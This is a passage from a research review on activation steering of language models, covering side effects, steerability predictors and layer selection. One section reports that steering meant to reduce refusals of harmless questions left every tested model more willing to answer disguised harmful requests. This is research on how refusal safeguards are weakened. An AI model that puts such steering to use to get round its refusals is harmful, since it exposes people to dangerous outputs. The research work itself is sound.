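They also tested one adaptive method, which turns steering off at any token whose activation is already beyond the average for examples with the behaviour. In Gemma 3 4B, this damaged the text less than constant steering at a strength of 1, but it also weakened control. Lowering the constant strength would probably have had the same two effects, so the result doesn't show that the adaptive method gives a better trade-off. The preference study and the two studies of side effects below didn't test any method that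 adapts the layer or strength to the input.

### Losses outside the tuning tests

An automatic search can limit side effects only if it measures them. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj tuned contrastive activation addition for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He scanned every layer and chose the one where steering had the largest effect on the behaviour. At that layer, he picked the strength that gave the largest gain while keeping losses on three general tests, including MMLU, within a limit. He then tested these fixed settings on new questions.

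The gains in behaviour were almost the same on new questions (12.4 percentage points) as on the tuning questions (12.5). The limits on side effects held less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, the search chose no steering in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, and only nine of the other 24 kept both their effect and their general ability on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, the search chose some steering in 55 combinations, and 40 of those kept both. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, so some settings may have failed the 1-point test only because of sampling noise.

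Performance also worsened outside the protected tests. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics fell by an average of 10 points, but the test had only 64 questions and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

Control in multiple choice also did not always carry over to written answers. The table gives the average score for each behaviour in these answers, on a scale from 0 to 4.

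| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended, but steering in either direction made hallucination slightly worse. The test used 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, so small differences are weak evidence. Some settings also made Llama 3.1 write without stopping, which multiple-choice tests cannot detect.

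Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, looked for side effects closer to the target behaviour. They tried to stop models from refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector to the activations, and the fifth projects a direction out of them. To protect safety, they tuned the strength to maximise the difference between the models' compliance with harmless questions and with harmful ones.

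Most of the methods worked by the usual tests. The models answered more harmless questions, kept most of their general ability and still refused most plainly harmful requests. But every method made every model less safe when harmful requests were disguised to get past its refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, also report a trade-off between control and safety.

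Goyal and Daumé trace the problem to the activations. In the model they examined, the activations for disguised requests lie close to those for harmless ones, so steering that makes the model more willing to answer one group also affects the other. Lowering the strength would reduce both the harm and the benefit. A gate that uses the same activations could also misclassify disguised requests as harmless. Tuning on disguised requests might help, but they warn that the result may not extend to new disguises.

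They found a similar pattern in a task unrelated to refusals. Steering made models follow a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training, and the models could still answer from memory when they had no document. But irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more.

### Predicting which behaviours one direction can steer

Testing every behaviour this thoroughly takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which ones a single vector can steer at all. Braun looked for predictors of this in the activations used to build the vector, using the 36 multiple-choice datasets and the Llama 2 model from the earlier study of unreliable steering. Steering again worked better where the activation differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and also where d′ was higher. In the six least steerable datasets, these differences pointed in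 scattered directions, some of them perpendicular to the steering vector.

The average difference is shorter when the pairs disagree. If two pairs have differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3), each difference has a length of 3.6 but their average, (2, 0), has a length of 2, a ratio of 1.8. For (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), the ratio is 1.03. In Braun's data, steerable behaviours had ratios closer to 1. Their vectors also stabilised with fewer examples, so an operator can check whether a behaviour may be hard to steer by building vectors from several random subsets and seeing whether they agree.

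Across 50 behaviours, however, *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked in written answers. This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because d′ depends on the spread within the groups as well as the gap between them. But Braun's result comes from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions, so it may not hold for long answers. *Look Before You Steer* reports that, in one 2-billion-parameter model, sparse autoencoder features had only a weak tendency to be harder to steer when their directions were close to those of other features, with correlations of about −0.2 to −0.3.

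For single-token targets, Billa's logit-lens scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a rank correlation of 0.85. An operator could therefore rule out some concepts with less compute by scoring them on a small model first.

### A bad setting or a bad direction

Researchers working on automatic selection reply that tests with fixed settings can make a good vector look useless. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a useful single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer differs between behaviours and steering works for some behaviours only in a narrow range of settings.

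The method measures how well the differences between pairs agree at the last token of the prompt and keeps the 15 layers with the highest agreement. It then automatically searches those layers and a range of strengths. On average across three model families, this took about 40% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best result found.

The objection applies to some of the failures above. The preference study tried only two layers for all 36 traits, so a trait that failed there might work at another layer. Emojis worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, and the reverse was true of onomatopoeia, which also suggests that the trait is not always the obstacle. The summarisation study didn't tune its layers either. But Raj scanned every layer and still found losses outside his tuning tests, and when Tan and colleagues repeated their layer sweep on the datasets that steered worst, they rarely found a better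 layer.

Robertson and colleagues' results also show a limit to what searching can do. They measured how much each behaviour's direction changes from one question to another. Behaviours whose direction changed more took longer to tune (a correlation of 0.44) and had worse results even after the search (−0.46), as one would expect if a single average vector fits such behaviours badly. However, the second correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best results, and some of those results might have improved with more than 50 trials.

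To tell whether the setting or the vector is at fault, an operator can measure how well the pairs agree at every layer before steering. If they agree well at a layer nobody has tried, the setting is more likely at fault, and that layer is worth searching. If they disagree at every layer, the vector is suspect. If pairs agree within each question but not between questions, the operator needs several vectors, or a new one for each prompt. In the tests of ACT, using several vectors improved truthfulness far more than adapting the strength did.

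Another check is to try a different vector at the same layer. In AxBench, directions trained on example answers clearly outperformed difference-of-means vectors at the same layers and with the same search over strengths, so much of the shortfall there came from the vectors. Neither check would have revealed the problem that Goyal and Daumé found, because their vectors changed the intended behaviour. Finding that kind of failure requires test prompts on which the model's behaviour should not change, including some unlike those used for tuning.
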